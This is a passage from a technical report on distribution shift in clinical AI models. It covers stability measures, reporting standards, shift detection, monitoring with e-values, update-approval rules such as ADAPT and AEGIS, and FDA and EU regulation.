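- y is the average cost at which the model counts as failing. An accuracy floor of 80% corresponds to y = 0.20.
- D(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far Q is from P.

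If group i makes up a share pᵢ of patients now and qᵢ in the new mix, the divergence is

D(Q‖P) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

It is zero when the mixes are identical and grows as they separate. The stability measure is the smallest divergence that raises the average cost to y:

I_y(P) = inf { D(Q‖P) : E_Q[R] ≥ y }

Here "inf" means the lowest value that the divergence can reach or approach. Searching over every possible Q would be hard, but a classical result turns the problem into a search for one number, λ:

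I_y(P) = sup over λ of { λy − ln E_P[exp(λR)] }

"Sup" means the highest value that the expression can reach or approach, and exp(λR) is e raised to the power λR. The number λ controls how strongly a new mix favours patients with high costs. For a given λ, build a mix Q_λ by multiplying each group's share by exp(λR) and rescaling the shares to add up to 1. Any mix Q then satisfies

D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖Q_λ) + λE_Q[R] − ln E_P[exp(λR)]

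Because a divergence is never negative, D(Q‖P) must be at least λy − ln E_P[exp(λR)] whenever Q has an average loss of at least y and λ is not negative. The two sides are equal when Q is the mix Q_λ whose average loss is exactly y, so that mix is the closest one to P at which the model fails.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose a hospital will not accept an error rate of 20%. Model A is wrong for 10% of patients in every group. Model B is wrong for 5% of patients in a group that makes up 90% of the population, and for 55% of the rest. Both models have an average error rate of 10%, since 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%.

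If the hard group grows to a share q, model B's error is 0.05 + 0.50q. This reaches 0.20 when q = 0.30, so the hard group has to triple from 10% to 30% of patients. The divergence is

0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) = 0.330 − 0.176 = 0.154

The search over λ gives the same answer. The best λ is 2.70, and 2.70 × 0.20 − ln(0.9e^(2.70×0.05) + 0.1e^(2.70×0.55)) is also 0.154.

Model A has an error of 10% in every group, so no reweighting of the groups can raise its error to 20%. In the formula, E_P[exp(λR)] is exp(0.1λ), so the expression becomes 0.2λ − 0.1λ = 0.1λ. This grows without limit as λ rises, so the stability is infinite.

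The comparison of models A and B depends on R being the error rate in a patient's group. If R were instead 1 for each patient the model got wrong and 0 for the others, both models would have a stability of 0.044, because the worst mix would contain more of the patients who happened to get a wrong result.

A divergence of 0.154 means little to most clinicians, so "the hard group triples to 30%" is a better headline. The divergence is still useful for bounding the probability that such a mix arises by chance. If 100 patients come independently from the current population, the probability that their average group error is 20% or more is at most exp(−100 × 0.154), about 2 in 10 million, so chance would be a poor explanation. This bound doesn't measure how likely the population itself is to change.

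### A test on later years of data

Namkoong and colleagues tried the measure on a US health survey. They took the position of an analyst in 2015 using 396 inputs to predict whether low-income people had visited a doctor's office in the previous two weeks. They let the mix of people change across ten core variables, including education, health status and hospital stays. Nobody can observe the model's true error rate for a given person, so they trained a second model to estimate it from those ten variables.

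| | Error in 2015 test data | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees (LightGBM) | 14.9% | 0.638 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.709 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.965 |

A hospital that chose by average error would have wrongly picked the boosted trees, which had the lowest error but were the least stable of the three models. On survey data from later years, up to 2018, they performed much worse, while the other two models performed about as well as before. The boosted trees had relied heavily on the number of home visits by health professionals, and the distribution of that variable changed.

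The evidence is limited to one dataset and three models. Logistic regression scored well above the random forest on the measure, although the two performed about equally well in later years, so the measure seems more useful for identifying a fragile model than for ranking sound ones. The failure threshold was an error rate of 44%, which is close to random guessing and far higher than most clinical uses could tolerate. The boosted trees were still the least stable when the team varied the threshold from 28% to 50%.

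### Fixing the size of the shift instead

The tester chooses a fraction of the patients, and Subbaswamy and colleagues' method finds the subgroup of that size with the highest expected loss, such as the highest error rate.

For model B, the worst 30% of patients includes the whole hard group plus some easier patients, and its error rate is (0.10 × 55% + 0.20 × 5%) / 0.30 = 21.7%. For model A, the error rate is 10% in the worst 30%, the same as in the remaining patients. The tester can also find a failure threshold by trying different fractions. Model B's error rate reaches 20% in its worst third of patients, where the hard group makes up 30%, the same mix that the stability measure gave.

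The method can also keep part of the population fixed. A tester who lets everything vary might find that a sepsis model does badly on a much older population, which is no help if the question is about blood tests. The tester therefore lists "immutable" variables, such as age and disease status, whose distribution must stay the same, and "mutable" ones, such as whether a doctor orders a test. The procedure has three steps:

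1. Train a second model to estimate the loss μ for each patient from both sets of variables.
2. For each combination of immutable values, find the cutoff η that leaves the chosen fraction s of patients above it.
3. Average the losses above the cutoffs, using the formula below.

worst-case loss = E_P[ (μ − η)₊ / s + η ]

The subscript plus means that negative values count as zero. For model B with s = 1/3 and no immutable variables, η is 0.05 and the average of (μ − η)₊ is 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05, so the result is 0.05 × 3 + 0.05 = 0.20. In real data, the second model's estimates can be biased, so Subbaswamy and colleagues add a correction based on the patients' actual losses, which also lets them calculate valid confidence intervals.

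Researchers tested a sepsis model on 10,000 emergency patients from a hospital that ordered a particular laboratory test for 11% of its patients. In the worst-case subset for the model, which contained 39% of the patients, the ordering rate was 23%, the same as at another hospital in the network with a similar population. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was close to the worst-case estimate and well inside its 95% interval. The model did worst where doctors ordered the test widely instead of selectively, but doubling the ordering rate reduced its accuracy only slightly.

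This is a useful check against a real shift, but it involves only one pair of hospitals, and using accuracy as the metric weakens it further. Sepsis affected 2.1% of patients in the data, so a model that never raised an alarm would be 97.9% accurate. A small fall in accuracy could therefore hide a large fall in sensitivity.

### Combining altered records with a new mix

Both methods only change how common each kind of patient is. Monitors can also give wrong readings, and Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, measure both kinds of change together. Their measure belongs to optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Each patient starts with a weight of 1. The tester can alter the patient's inputs, change the weight to w, or do both, at a cost of

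θ₁ × w × (squared change in inputs) + θ₂ × (w ln w − w + 1)

The weights must still average 1. θ₁ sets the penalty for altering data, and θ₂ sets the penalty for reweighting. Stability is the lowest average penalty per patient that raises the model's loss to the failure point. If θ₁ is infinite, only reweighting is possible, and the measure equals Namkoong and colleagues' measure multiplied by θ₂. If θ₂ is infinite, only the data can change.

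Altering patients' data can make model A fail. Suppose the model classifies 900 of 1,000 patients correctly, and the 100 of those closest to its decision threshold would each cross it if one blood result changed by 0.5 standard deviations. Changing those results raises the error from 10% to 20%, at an average cost per patient of 0.1 × 0.5² × θ₁ = 0.025θ₁. The infinite stability calculated earlier therefore doesn't mean that the model is safe from a badly calibrated analyser.

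Blanchet and colleagues applied the measure to networks that predicted death in 6,882 Brazilian patients with COVID-19. A network trained on deliberately altered inputs was the most stable when the penalty for altering data was low. One trained to put extra weight on high-loss patients did better when the penalty for reweighting patients was low. The ranking of models therefore depends on the penalties, which have no clinical meaning. No hospital can say how many standard deviations of error in a glucose reading are equivalent to twice as many elderly patients. Results for several pairs of penalties are more informative than a single score.

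The squared change in inputs also does not account for how measurements relate to one another, so the smallest alteration might describe an impossible patient, such as one whose blood pressure readings contradict each other.

### What the patient-mix calculations miss

Reweighting cannot add patients who are absent from the data. If Q contains a kind of patient that P lacks, the KL divergence is infinite, even if Q is plausible. For example, Subbaswamy and colleagues note that events occur in intensive care units that emergency department data can't contain. Blanchet and colleagues' measure can give patients new input values, but the version they used in most of their tests keeps each patient's outcome fixed, which assumes that the new values would not have changed it.

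That assumption rules out concept shift, and reweighting also keeps the error rate for each kind of patient fixed. If a new laboratory assay raised model A's error to 25% in every group, the model would fail without any change in patient mix.

The result also depends on which variables the tester includes. Suppose model B's hard group consists of patients with a rare gene variant, and the hospital records only age and sex. If the variant is equally common in all ages and both sexes, every group defined by age and sex has an error rate of 10%. The test then can't distinguish model B from model A, and both have infinite measured stability.

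Even when the right variables are available, the test set may include few of the patients who matter most. In a test set of 300, model B's hard group would have 30 patients, and the model should get 16 or 17 of them wrong. By chance it might get only 13 wrong, an error rate of 43%. The model would then seem to fail only once the hard group reached 39% of patients, instead of 30%, and the estimated stability would be 0.30, almost double the true value.

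Estimates get less reliable as the failure point moves further from the average. Namkoong and colleagues prove that for quantities with a long tail, such as length of stay, the error of even the best possible method then shrinks unusually slowly as patients are added. Halving an estimate's error normally takes four times as many patients, but it takes 16 times as many if the error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size. Error rates can't exceed 100%, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly, but an estimate for a distant failure point still depends mostly on a few patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that for very small subgroups, the second model may smooth over rare patients with high losses and so make the worst case look better than it is.

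### What reporting standards require

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the main reporting checklist for clinical prediction models, with 27 items divided into 52 parts. Researchers should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups (item 23a), and identify how the test data differ from the development data (item 16). They should also explain how they chose any decision threshold (item 15) and, for a new model, how users should handle poor or missing inputs (item 27a). They need to report differences in performance between hospitals only "if examined" (item 23b).

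None of the items requires a stress test, a performance floor or a failure threshold. A hospital could read a study that follows the whole checklist and still not know how much noise the model can tolerate. However, Collins and colleagues describe the list as a minimum, so researchers can add these results. The checklist covers reporting, not quality. A companion tool, PROBAST+AI, covers the risk of bias and whether a model suits its intended use, according to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*.

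Other standards cover some of the same topics. STARD-AI, for studies of diagnostic accuracy, appeared in 2025 and adds 18 new or modified items to an older checklist, according to a comparison in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* lists STARD-AI's main additions, which include the origin of the data, preprocessing, external evaluation and fairness. CLAIM, for medical imaging, has an item on image acquisition. Robustness is one of the six principles of the FUTURE-AI consensus guideline, according to *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*. For models that combine images and text, *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* recommends publishing stress tests and examples of failures alongside the main results, and notes that researchers test robustness only occasionally.

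The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices comes closest to an official performance floor. It recommends that product labels give the performance criteria set before the validation study, results with confidence intervals, and known limitations. It also recommends that labels break results down by patient group, site and equipment, and list compatible devices and acquisition protocols. A manufacturer could follow these recommendations without stating how far a scan can depart from the approved protocol before the model fails. The guidance is non-binding, and the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on the agency's B-list.

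Checklists also leave room for interpretation. *AID-RT*, which proposes a standard information sheet for radiotherapy models, cites a study in which six researchers scored ten papers with the TRIPOD and PROBAST guidelines and agreed no more often than chance. It also says such checklists are not meant to support routine clinical use. A short table of numbers is easier for a hospital to check. The table below uses the invented appendicitis model, and its last column gives the nearest TRIPOD+AI item.

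| What to report | Invented example | Nearest item |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical use | Puts CT scans with signs of appendicitis first in the radiologist's queue | 3b |
| Model version and decision threshold | Version 2.1; flags scores above 0.40 | 15 |
| Metric, performance floor and reason | Sensitivity of 85%, matching current practice; set before testing | 12e (metric only) |
| Test patients | 200 with appendicitis, including 40 over 120 kg | 20b |
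| Change and severity scale | Simulated noise, 0% to 100% above normal in steps of 20 points | None |
| Failure threshold, all patients | 82% added noise (95% interval 54% to over 100%) | None |
| Failure threshold, subgroups | Over 120 kg: 47% (0% to 80%); others: over 100% | 23a (performance only) |
| Combined changes | With strong motion blur, the threshold for all patients falls to 15% | None |
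| Patient mix | At the planned dose, fails if patients over 120 kg rise from 20% to 58% of cases (KL divergence 0.34) | 23b |
| Not tested | Children, other scanners, changes in how appendicitis appears | 26 |
| Resulting limit on use | Keep the normal dose for patients over 120 kg until a larger test is complete | 27a |

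## Detecting a shift in use, finding its cause and updating the model

A hospital can measure changes in a deployed model's inputs within days, but the outcomes that would show whether the model has got worse may take months or years to arrive. Input changes are an unreliable substitute for those outcomes, because some are harmless and a model can get worse without any visible change in its inputs.

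### Harmless changes and invisible ones

Suppose a model adds 0.01 to a patient's log-odds of sepsis for each standard deviation of zinc in the blood, and 1.0 for each standard deviation of lactate. If average zinc rises by two standard deviations, any statistical test will flag it, but a predicted risk of 20% becomes only 20.3%. If average lactate rises by 0.3 standard deviations, which is harder to notice, 20% becomes 25%. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) explain in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* that a large shift can have little effect on measured performance, because the shifted variable may have little influence on the model's predictions or the performance metric may be insensitive to the change. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) adds that a small shift can have a large effect.

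Even the lactate change may do no harm. The 25% may be correct if the hospital is admitting sicker patients, but it is wrong if a new analyser reads too high. The lactate values alone aren't enough to tell which has happened.

In a pure concept shift, the inputs don't change. A resistant strain of bacteria might raise the death rate among patients with a given set of results from 10% to 15%. The model would receive the same data and return the same scores, so the error could be detected only from the deaths.

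Checks on one variable at a time also miss records that have been matched to the wrong patient. If a software fault attaches each patient's blood results to someone else's vital signs, every column keeps its old average and spread while the predictions become useless. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) points out that a single bad input can also cause a confident wrong prediction without moving any average. Each scan or record therefore needs a quality check, in addition to monitoring of the whole stream.

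### Telling prevalence shift from covariate shift without labels

The shift-identification method that Roschewitz and colleagues published in 2024 needs no diagnoses from the new patients. It uses the diagnostic model's outputs and a second set of numbers, image features from a self-supervised encoder, which is a network that learned to summarise images without any labels. The team uses "covariate shift" for both a new scanner and a new mix of patients. The method has five steps:

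1. Compare the new images with a reference set from the model's validation, by outputs and by features. If neither differs significantly, stop.
2. Estimate the prevalence of disease in the new images.
3. Resample the reference set to have that prevalence.
4. Compare the features again. If the difference has gone, the cause is prevalence shift.
5. If the difference remains, there is covariate shift. Now compare the outputs again. If they differed before the resampling and no longer do, prevalence has shifted too. Otherwise the cause is covariate shift alone.

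For example, if pneumonia has risen from 10% to 20% of X-rays, a reference set with 20% pneumonia should look like the new images, unless the hospital has also changed its scanner.

The team tested this on two collections of chest X-rays (for pneumonia), on EMBED mammograms (for breast density) and on retinal photographs from three sources (for diabetic eye disease). They created each shift by resampling the images to change the disease rate, scanner, site or share of women by a known amount, and drew 200 test sets for each setting.

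Neither comparing outputs nor comparing features was enough by itself. Outputs alone revealed fewer than 5% of the changes in sex mix on chest X-rays, and 25% of the scanner changes in sets of 250 mammography exams. Features from any trained encoder revealed at least 80% of those scanner changes, but features alone missed more than half of the prevalence shifts. With 1,000 images, the two together detected nearly every type of shift over 80% of the time. The choice of encoder also mattered. The diagnostic model's own features did poorly on subtle changes, presumably because its training had kept only what was relevant to the disease.

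| Type of shift | Test set | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 images | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 images | 95% |
| Scanner or site | 500 images (250 mammography exams) | 89% |
| Prevalence with scanner, site or sex | 1,000 images | 85% |

The last figure averages uneven results. When a change in scanner or site coincided with a change in prevalence, the method was right every time on retinal photographs but only 77% of the time on PadChest X-rays and 79% on EMBED. Step 2 is probably part of the difficulty. Without labels, prevalence must be estimated from the model's outputs, and new image software that raises every score, as in Scotland, looks much like a rise in prevalence.

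The method also has no category for concept shift, and it measures changes in features and outputs without showing whether the model's performance has worsened. If the features have shifted and the outputs haven't, the share of patients flagged can't have changed much, but the model may still be ranking patients less accurately.

### Dividing a performance drop into its causes

When outcomes arrive and show that performance has fallen, the hospital can ask how much of the fall comes from different patients and how much from a changed relation between inputs and outcome. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) separates the two by comparing old and new patients only where their inputs overlap.

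Let P be the old mix of patients and Q the new one. R_P(x) is the model's error rate for patients with inputs x in the old setting, and R_Q(x) is the same in the new setting. S is a shared mix that gives most weight to patients common in both. Then

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first and third terms measure the effect of the change in patient mix, and the second measures concept shift. If a kind of patient makes up a share p of the old mix and q of the new one, its weight in S is proportional to pq/(p + q).

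In this invented example, a hospital reorganises its wards. For simplicity, the type of ward is the only input.

| | Share before | Share after | Shared mix | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical patients | 75% | 25% | 50% | 4% | 4% |
| Medical patients | 25% | 75% | 50% | 20% | 28% |

The average error rises from 8% to 22%. On the shared mix, it is 12% with the old error rates and 16% with the new ones. Moving from the old patient mix to the shared one therefore adds 12 − 8 = 4 points, the change in error rates adds 16 − 12 = 4 points, and moving from the shared mix to the new one adds 22 − 16 = 6 points. Patient mix accounts for 10 of the 14 points and concept shift for 4.

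Which repair to try depends on which term is large. If the first is large, the old data already contain enough of the difficult patients, and retraining with more weight on them may work. If the second is large, the model needs new outcome data or a new input that explains the change. If the third is large, the likely problem is patients who were rare or absent in the old data, so the hospital has to collect data on more of them.

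The split between patient mix and concept shift is partly a matter of convention. Feng and colleagues change the patient mix first and then measure concept shift on the new patients. Applied to the same numbers, their method gives 8 points for mix and 6 for concept shift. Both answers are valid, because the extra errors affect only medical patients, whose numbers grew at the same time, and the two methods divide that overlap differently. A hospital can conclude that the cause was mostly patient mix, but the exact percentages depend on the method.

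Real data contain too many kinds of patient to list, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell earlier patients from new ones and give little weight to patients it can easily tell apart. They tested this on census data and satellite images, not medical data. In one case, a model that predicted employment was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland.

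Feng and colleagues attribute a change in a model's performance to shifts in individual variables. In their example, a model that predicts hospital readmission is trained on all patients and then used on people with heart failure. The change in performance varies between kinds of patient, and they score each diagnosis code by how much of that variation its shift explains. Two codes with the same score may need different remedies. Retraining may help if a diagnosis is recorded more often because heart-failure patients have it more often, but if their clinic just records it more carefully, it may be better to fix the record-keeping. The scores come with confidence intervals, which matter because there are usually few labelled patients from the new setting. The method doesn't require a full causal diagram, but it must assume what a shift in one variable alone would look like, and a wrong assumption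 could attribute the change to the wrong variable.

### Testing for a drop when labels come late

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch. They argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests whose error rates are known, and that a test for changed data should be separate from a test for worse performance. If M₀ is performance at launch, M₁ is performance now and τ is the largest acceptable loss, the second test starts from the assumption

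M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

and raises an alarm only when the data contradict it. With a launch sensitivity of 90% and a τ of 5 points, the alarm needs good evidence that sensitivity is now below 85%.

When labels are scarce, the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the model still works. If the model catches 15 of the first 20 cases, its estimated sensitivity is 75%, but a model with a true sensitivity of 85% would catch 15 or fewer about 17% of the time, so the test raises no alarm. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% four times out of five takes about 70 confirmed cases, or about 3,500 patients at a prevalence of 2%. A stricter design keeps the model in use only while the confidence interval rules out a loss larger than τ.

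Some labels also arrive later than others. A cancer that the model flags may be confirmed within weeks, while one it misses may surface a year later, so early estimates of sensitivity are too high. Comparing groups of patients with the same length of follow-up partly avoids this bias. Experts can also review a random sample of unflagged patients. Dolin and colleagues suggest active labelling, which sends experts the most informative cases first. This saves effort, but the chosen cases aren't typical, so analysts have to weight them to account for how they were selected.

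Repeated testing creates false alarms. A weekly test at the usual 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if nothing has changed, assuming the weekly results are independent. Large hospitals have many models to monitor. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* reports about 70 AI features in use at Inova Health in Virginia, with 12 or more arriving each month, and over 100 live uses at Mount Sinai. Testing 100 tools weekly at that level would produce about five false alarms a week, and staff would soon start ignoring them.

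The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of 52 weekly tests would use a level of about 0.1%. This makes real drops harder to detect. Dolin and colleagues point to newer procedures that stay valid however often someone looks, some of them built on a running score called an e-value. Suppose a model must wrongly flag no more than 10% of healthy patients. The score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 for each healthy patient the model flags and by 0.944 for each one it doesn't. At a true rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. At a true rate of 15%, it reaches 20 after about 250 healthy patients on average. These multipliers were chosen to detect a rate of 15%. At 12%, the score would tend to drift down slightly, so the hospital has to decide in advance what size of failure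 it wants to catch.

### Turning a failure threshold into an alarm

An alarm on inputs is easier to act on when a stress test has already shown how much the inputs can change before the model fails. In the invented appendicitis example, the hospital has repeated its noise test with 400 patients over 120 kg who have appendicitis. The failure threshold for this group is 47% added noise, with an interval from 35% to 57%.

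If noise in a uniform patch of liver now averages 12 Hounsfield units in these patients, the failure threshold corresponds to 17.6 units and the lower end of the interval to 16.2. The hospital could ignore the model's result for any scan above 16.2 units and let staff prioritise that scan as they did before. It could also investigate when the weekly average passes 14 units, which leaves time to find the cause before many scans reach the limit. Neither rule needs confirmed diagnoses, so both work from the first day of a new protocol. However, the hospital has to measure noise the same way in the test and in practice.

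A hospital can also set an alarm for changes in case mix. Model B from the earlier example fails when its hard group grows from 10% to 30% of patients. A hospital with 200 patients a month could set the alarm at 20%, or 40 patients. The alarm would almost never sound by chance if the true share were still 10%, and it would almost certainly sound if the share had reached 30%.

Such alarms detect only the changes that someone thought to test. New image software might raise every score without changing the noise level. The share of patients flagged is therefore also worth monitoring, since it is available immediately and would have revealed the jump in Scotland within weeks.

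### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the model | Harm is likely and the cause unknown | A way to work without it | Patients lose any benefit |
| Change the decision threshold | Scores have moved together and the ranking is intact | Recent confirmed cases | Predicted risks stay wrong |
| Recalibrate | Risks are too high or low and the ranking is intact | Recent outcomes, or the new prevalence if nothing else changed | The correction fits the wrong type of shift |
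| Retrain | The ranking has got worse | Many recent labelled patients | New errors in patients the old version handled well |
| Build for durability | Gradual change is likely | Data or models from several past periods | Little help with a change that has no precedent |

Simpler repairs can be enough. For the mammography product in Scotland, separate thresholds largely solved the problem. Recalibration suits a model that still ranks patients well but whose predicted risks have drifted, like the kidney-injury models that researchers followed for nine years.

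Retraining is the most powerful response to a shift and the hardest to check. A network updated on recent patients can lose what it had learned about rare diseases or small groups, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Guan and colleagues list some defences, such as mixing old cases into the new training data or freezing parts of the network. Guo and colleagues found that domain adaptation, a more elaborate method, added little to ordinary retraining.

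A vendor that hosts a hospital's model may update it without the hospital requesting the change. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions several months apart and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of these differences may be ordinary randomness, which is a reason to run a fixed set of cases several times at the start and again after every update.

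### ADAPT: a model that ages more slowly

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, tried to reduce the need for retraining. Their method, ADAPT, prepares a model for changes that resemble past ones:

1. Fit a separate regression model to each past year and to the current year.
2. Form weighted mixtures of these models, and keep the ones that still predict well for current patients held out of the fitting. These stand for plausible futures.
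3. Choose the model whose worst error across those futures is smallest.

Only the coefficients of the old models are needed, so the hospital doesn't have to keep or share old patient records for this purpose.

The team predicted suicide attempts within a year of a visit, using records of mental-health patients at Mass General Brigham in Boston. The period covered the change from ICD-9 to ICD-10 and the start of the pandemic. They measured ageing as the share of a model's advantage over guessing that disappears when the model is Δ years old:

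ageing = average of (AUC of a new model − AUC of a model Δ years old) / (AUC of the new model − 0.5)

For example, if a new model has an AUC of 0.85, an ageing loss of 7.7% means the old model has an AUC of about 0.82.

| Method | AUC, same year | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| One model for all years so far | 0.800 | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| TransGLM (borrows from similar past years) | 0.794 | 6.5% | 18.0% |
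| Current year only | 0.763 | – | over 17% |
| Maximin (guards against every past year) | 0.730 | 3.5% | 5.2% |

Maximin's performance fell least over eight years, but mainly because it started lower. On patients from 2020, models from earlier years had an average AUC of 0.881 for ADAPT, 0.846 for the pooled model and 0.808 for Maximin. On patients from Duke University's hospitals in the same year, the figures were 0.800, 0.771 and 0.730. ADAPT's coefficients for the most influential inputs also varied about half as much from year to year as those of models trained on a single year, which is consistent with ADAPT relying on relationships that persist over time.

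This evidence from two health systems is encouraging, but it covers only one outcome. The eight-year figures rest on only a few pairs of years, because the earliest models date from 2010. The study sampled 20 patients without an attempt for each patient with one, and it reports AUC, so it can't show whether the predicted risks stayed accurate. Xiong and colleagues also acknowledge that the method assumes the future will be broadly like the past, and that an event as new as another pandemic would need other measures.

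### AEGIS: rules for approving an update

When a company does retrain a model, someone has to decide whether the new version may replace the old one. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, published a set of rules for this in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. The rules use a fixed "golden" test set, which never enters training, and a batch of recent patients, which joins the training data after testing. For a sepsis model, the decision on a new version follows this order:

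1. **Reject** it if its sensitivity on the golden set is below 0.65.
2. Otherwise, send it to **clinical review** if sensitivity is below 0.66, specificity is below 0.60, or sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version.
3. Otherwise, give **conditional approval**, with closer monitoring, if 30–70% of the monitored inputs have shifted significantly or a fairness or explainability score is poor.
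4. Otherwise, **approve** it.

A separate **alarm** goes off if the version already in use falls below its own minimum performance on recent patients, if it does clearly worse on them than on the golden set, or if more than 90% of inputs have shifted. Keeping the two decisions separate makes it possible to record the worst case, in which the old model is failing and the new one is no better.

The team ran the rules on intensive care records from a public sepsis competition, with 4,067 patients in the golden set. From round 6 on, they chose the data to trigger particular decisions.

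| Round | New data | Sensitivity of new version | Inputs shifted | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | More patients from hospital A | 0.723–0.753 | 0% | Approve | No |
| 6 | Patients from hospital B | 0.809 | 41% | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | Clean batch, contaminated training data | 0.702 | 0% | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 patients with extreme values | 0.697 | 100% | Approve | Yes |
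| 9 | Clean batch | 0.824 | 3% | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | 100% | Reject | Yes |

The approval in round 8 is odd because the new version had a lower sensitivity than the one sent to review in round 7, and was further below the first version's 0.723 than the rules allow. Afdideh and colleagues report that a simpler form of the system would have sent it to review, but the full system, which includes a provision they call gold-standard deferral, approved it. The bands for shifted inputs also leave a gap. A batch in which 80% of inputs have shifted is too extreme for conditional approval but not extreme enough for the alarm, so the ordered rules could approve the new version without flagging the shift. Because every batch joins the training data whatever the decision, the corrupted records made up about half of the training set by round 10 and would spoil the next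 version too unless someone removed them.

Another test used real differences between the two hospitals. The team drew 100 batches from each and counted how many crossed the 30% threshold.

| Patients per batch | AUC for telling the hospitals apart | Hospital B batches flagged | Hospital A batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 11% | 0% |
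| 500 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |

In batches of 100 patients, the share of shifted inputs separated the hospitals perfectly, but no batch was flagged because the share averaged only 15%, below the published threshold. A small hospital using that threshold could wait months for a warning even though the shift was already detectable in its data. A lower threshold for small batches would help. There were no false alarms in 100 batches, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

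The second application, outlining brain tumours on MRI, used a simpler choice between approval and rejection. To be approved, a new version had to match the last approved one on the golden set. Version 7 reached a Dice score of 0.742, and the next five were rejected with scores between 0.698 and 0.723. On the recent batches, however, scores rose from 0.892 in round 7 to between 0.900 and 0.931 in the next four rounds. The later scans may have been easier. Still, the result shows a weakness of any fixed test set, which allows a clean comparison between versions but represents past patients.

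In their March 2026 preprint, Afdideh and colleagues call all their thresholds illustrative and the study a proof of concept. They recommend confidence intervals instead of simple cut-offs when fewer than about 500 recent patients are available, which will often be the case. The sepsis model used data from each patient's whole stay, so it could not have provided early warning. The drift score covers one input at a time and doesn't measure concept shift.

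### What regulators require

In the United States, most AI devices are locked after authorisation, so they don't learn from new patients, and a significant change can require a new submission to the FDA. Under FDA guidance from August 2025, a manufacturer can describe planned changes in a predetermined change control plan, along with the protocol for developing and testing them and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, changes within its limits need no further submission. A mammography company could seek permission to reset its decision threshold after a machine upgrade, provided that sensitivity stayed above a stated minimum.

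The plan is optional, and the guidance isn't binding. Afdideh and colleagues observe that the guidance also doesn't specify which metrics should trigger an update or what values are acceptable. The FDA's reporting system offers little help, because gradual drift is not an adverse event and so can't be reported, according to a review they cite of 943 adverse events involving AI devices from 2010 to 2023.

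The European Union's Medical Devices Regulation, which is binding and already applies, requires manufacturers to collect and evaluate data on their devices after sale, under a written surveillance plan. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) notes that the regulation has no rules specific to AI that changes over time. An update may need only new documentation or, if it is extensive enough, a new conformity assessment, the check a device must pass before sale. No EU law yet offers a direct equivalent of the American plan.

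The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Under Article 43(4), changes that the manufacturer specified and documented at the first conformity assessment don't trigger a new one. Article 72 requires monitoring after sale, subject to transitional deadlines, as Newsbeast reports. According to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), Article 26 requires hospitals to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk duties start in August 2027 for medical devices that need an outside conformity assessment, so they are not yet in force for those devices in December 2026.

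Some widely used models fall outside device regulation. Cognizant points out that the Epic sepsis model had no FDA clearance because it was used as decision-support software, which left each hospital to oversee it. Mount Sinai has set up an assurance lab whose staff test higher-risk tools for performance and bias before launch and monitor them afterwards. Each tool may need its own workflow map, test design and monitoring plan, so the staff are now trying out software to shorten the work.
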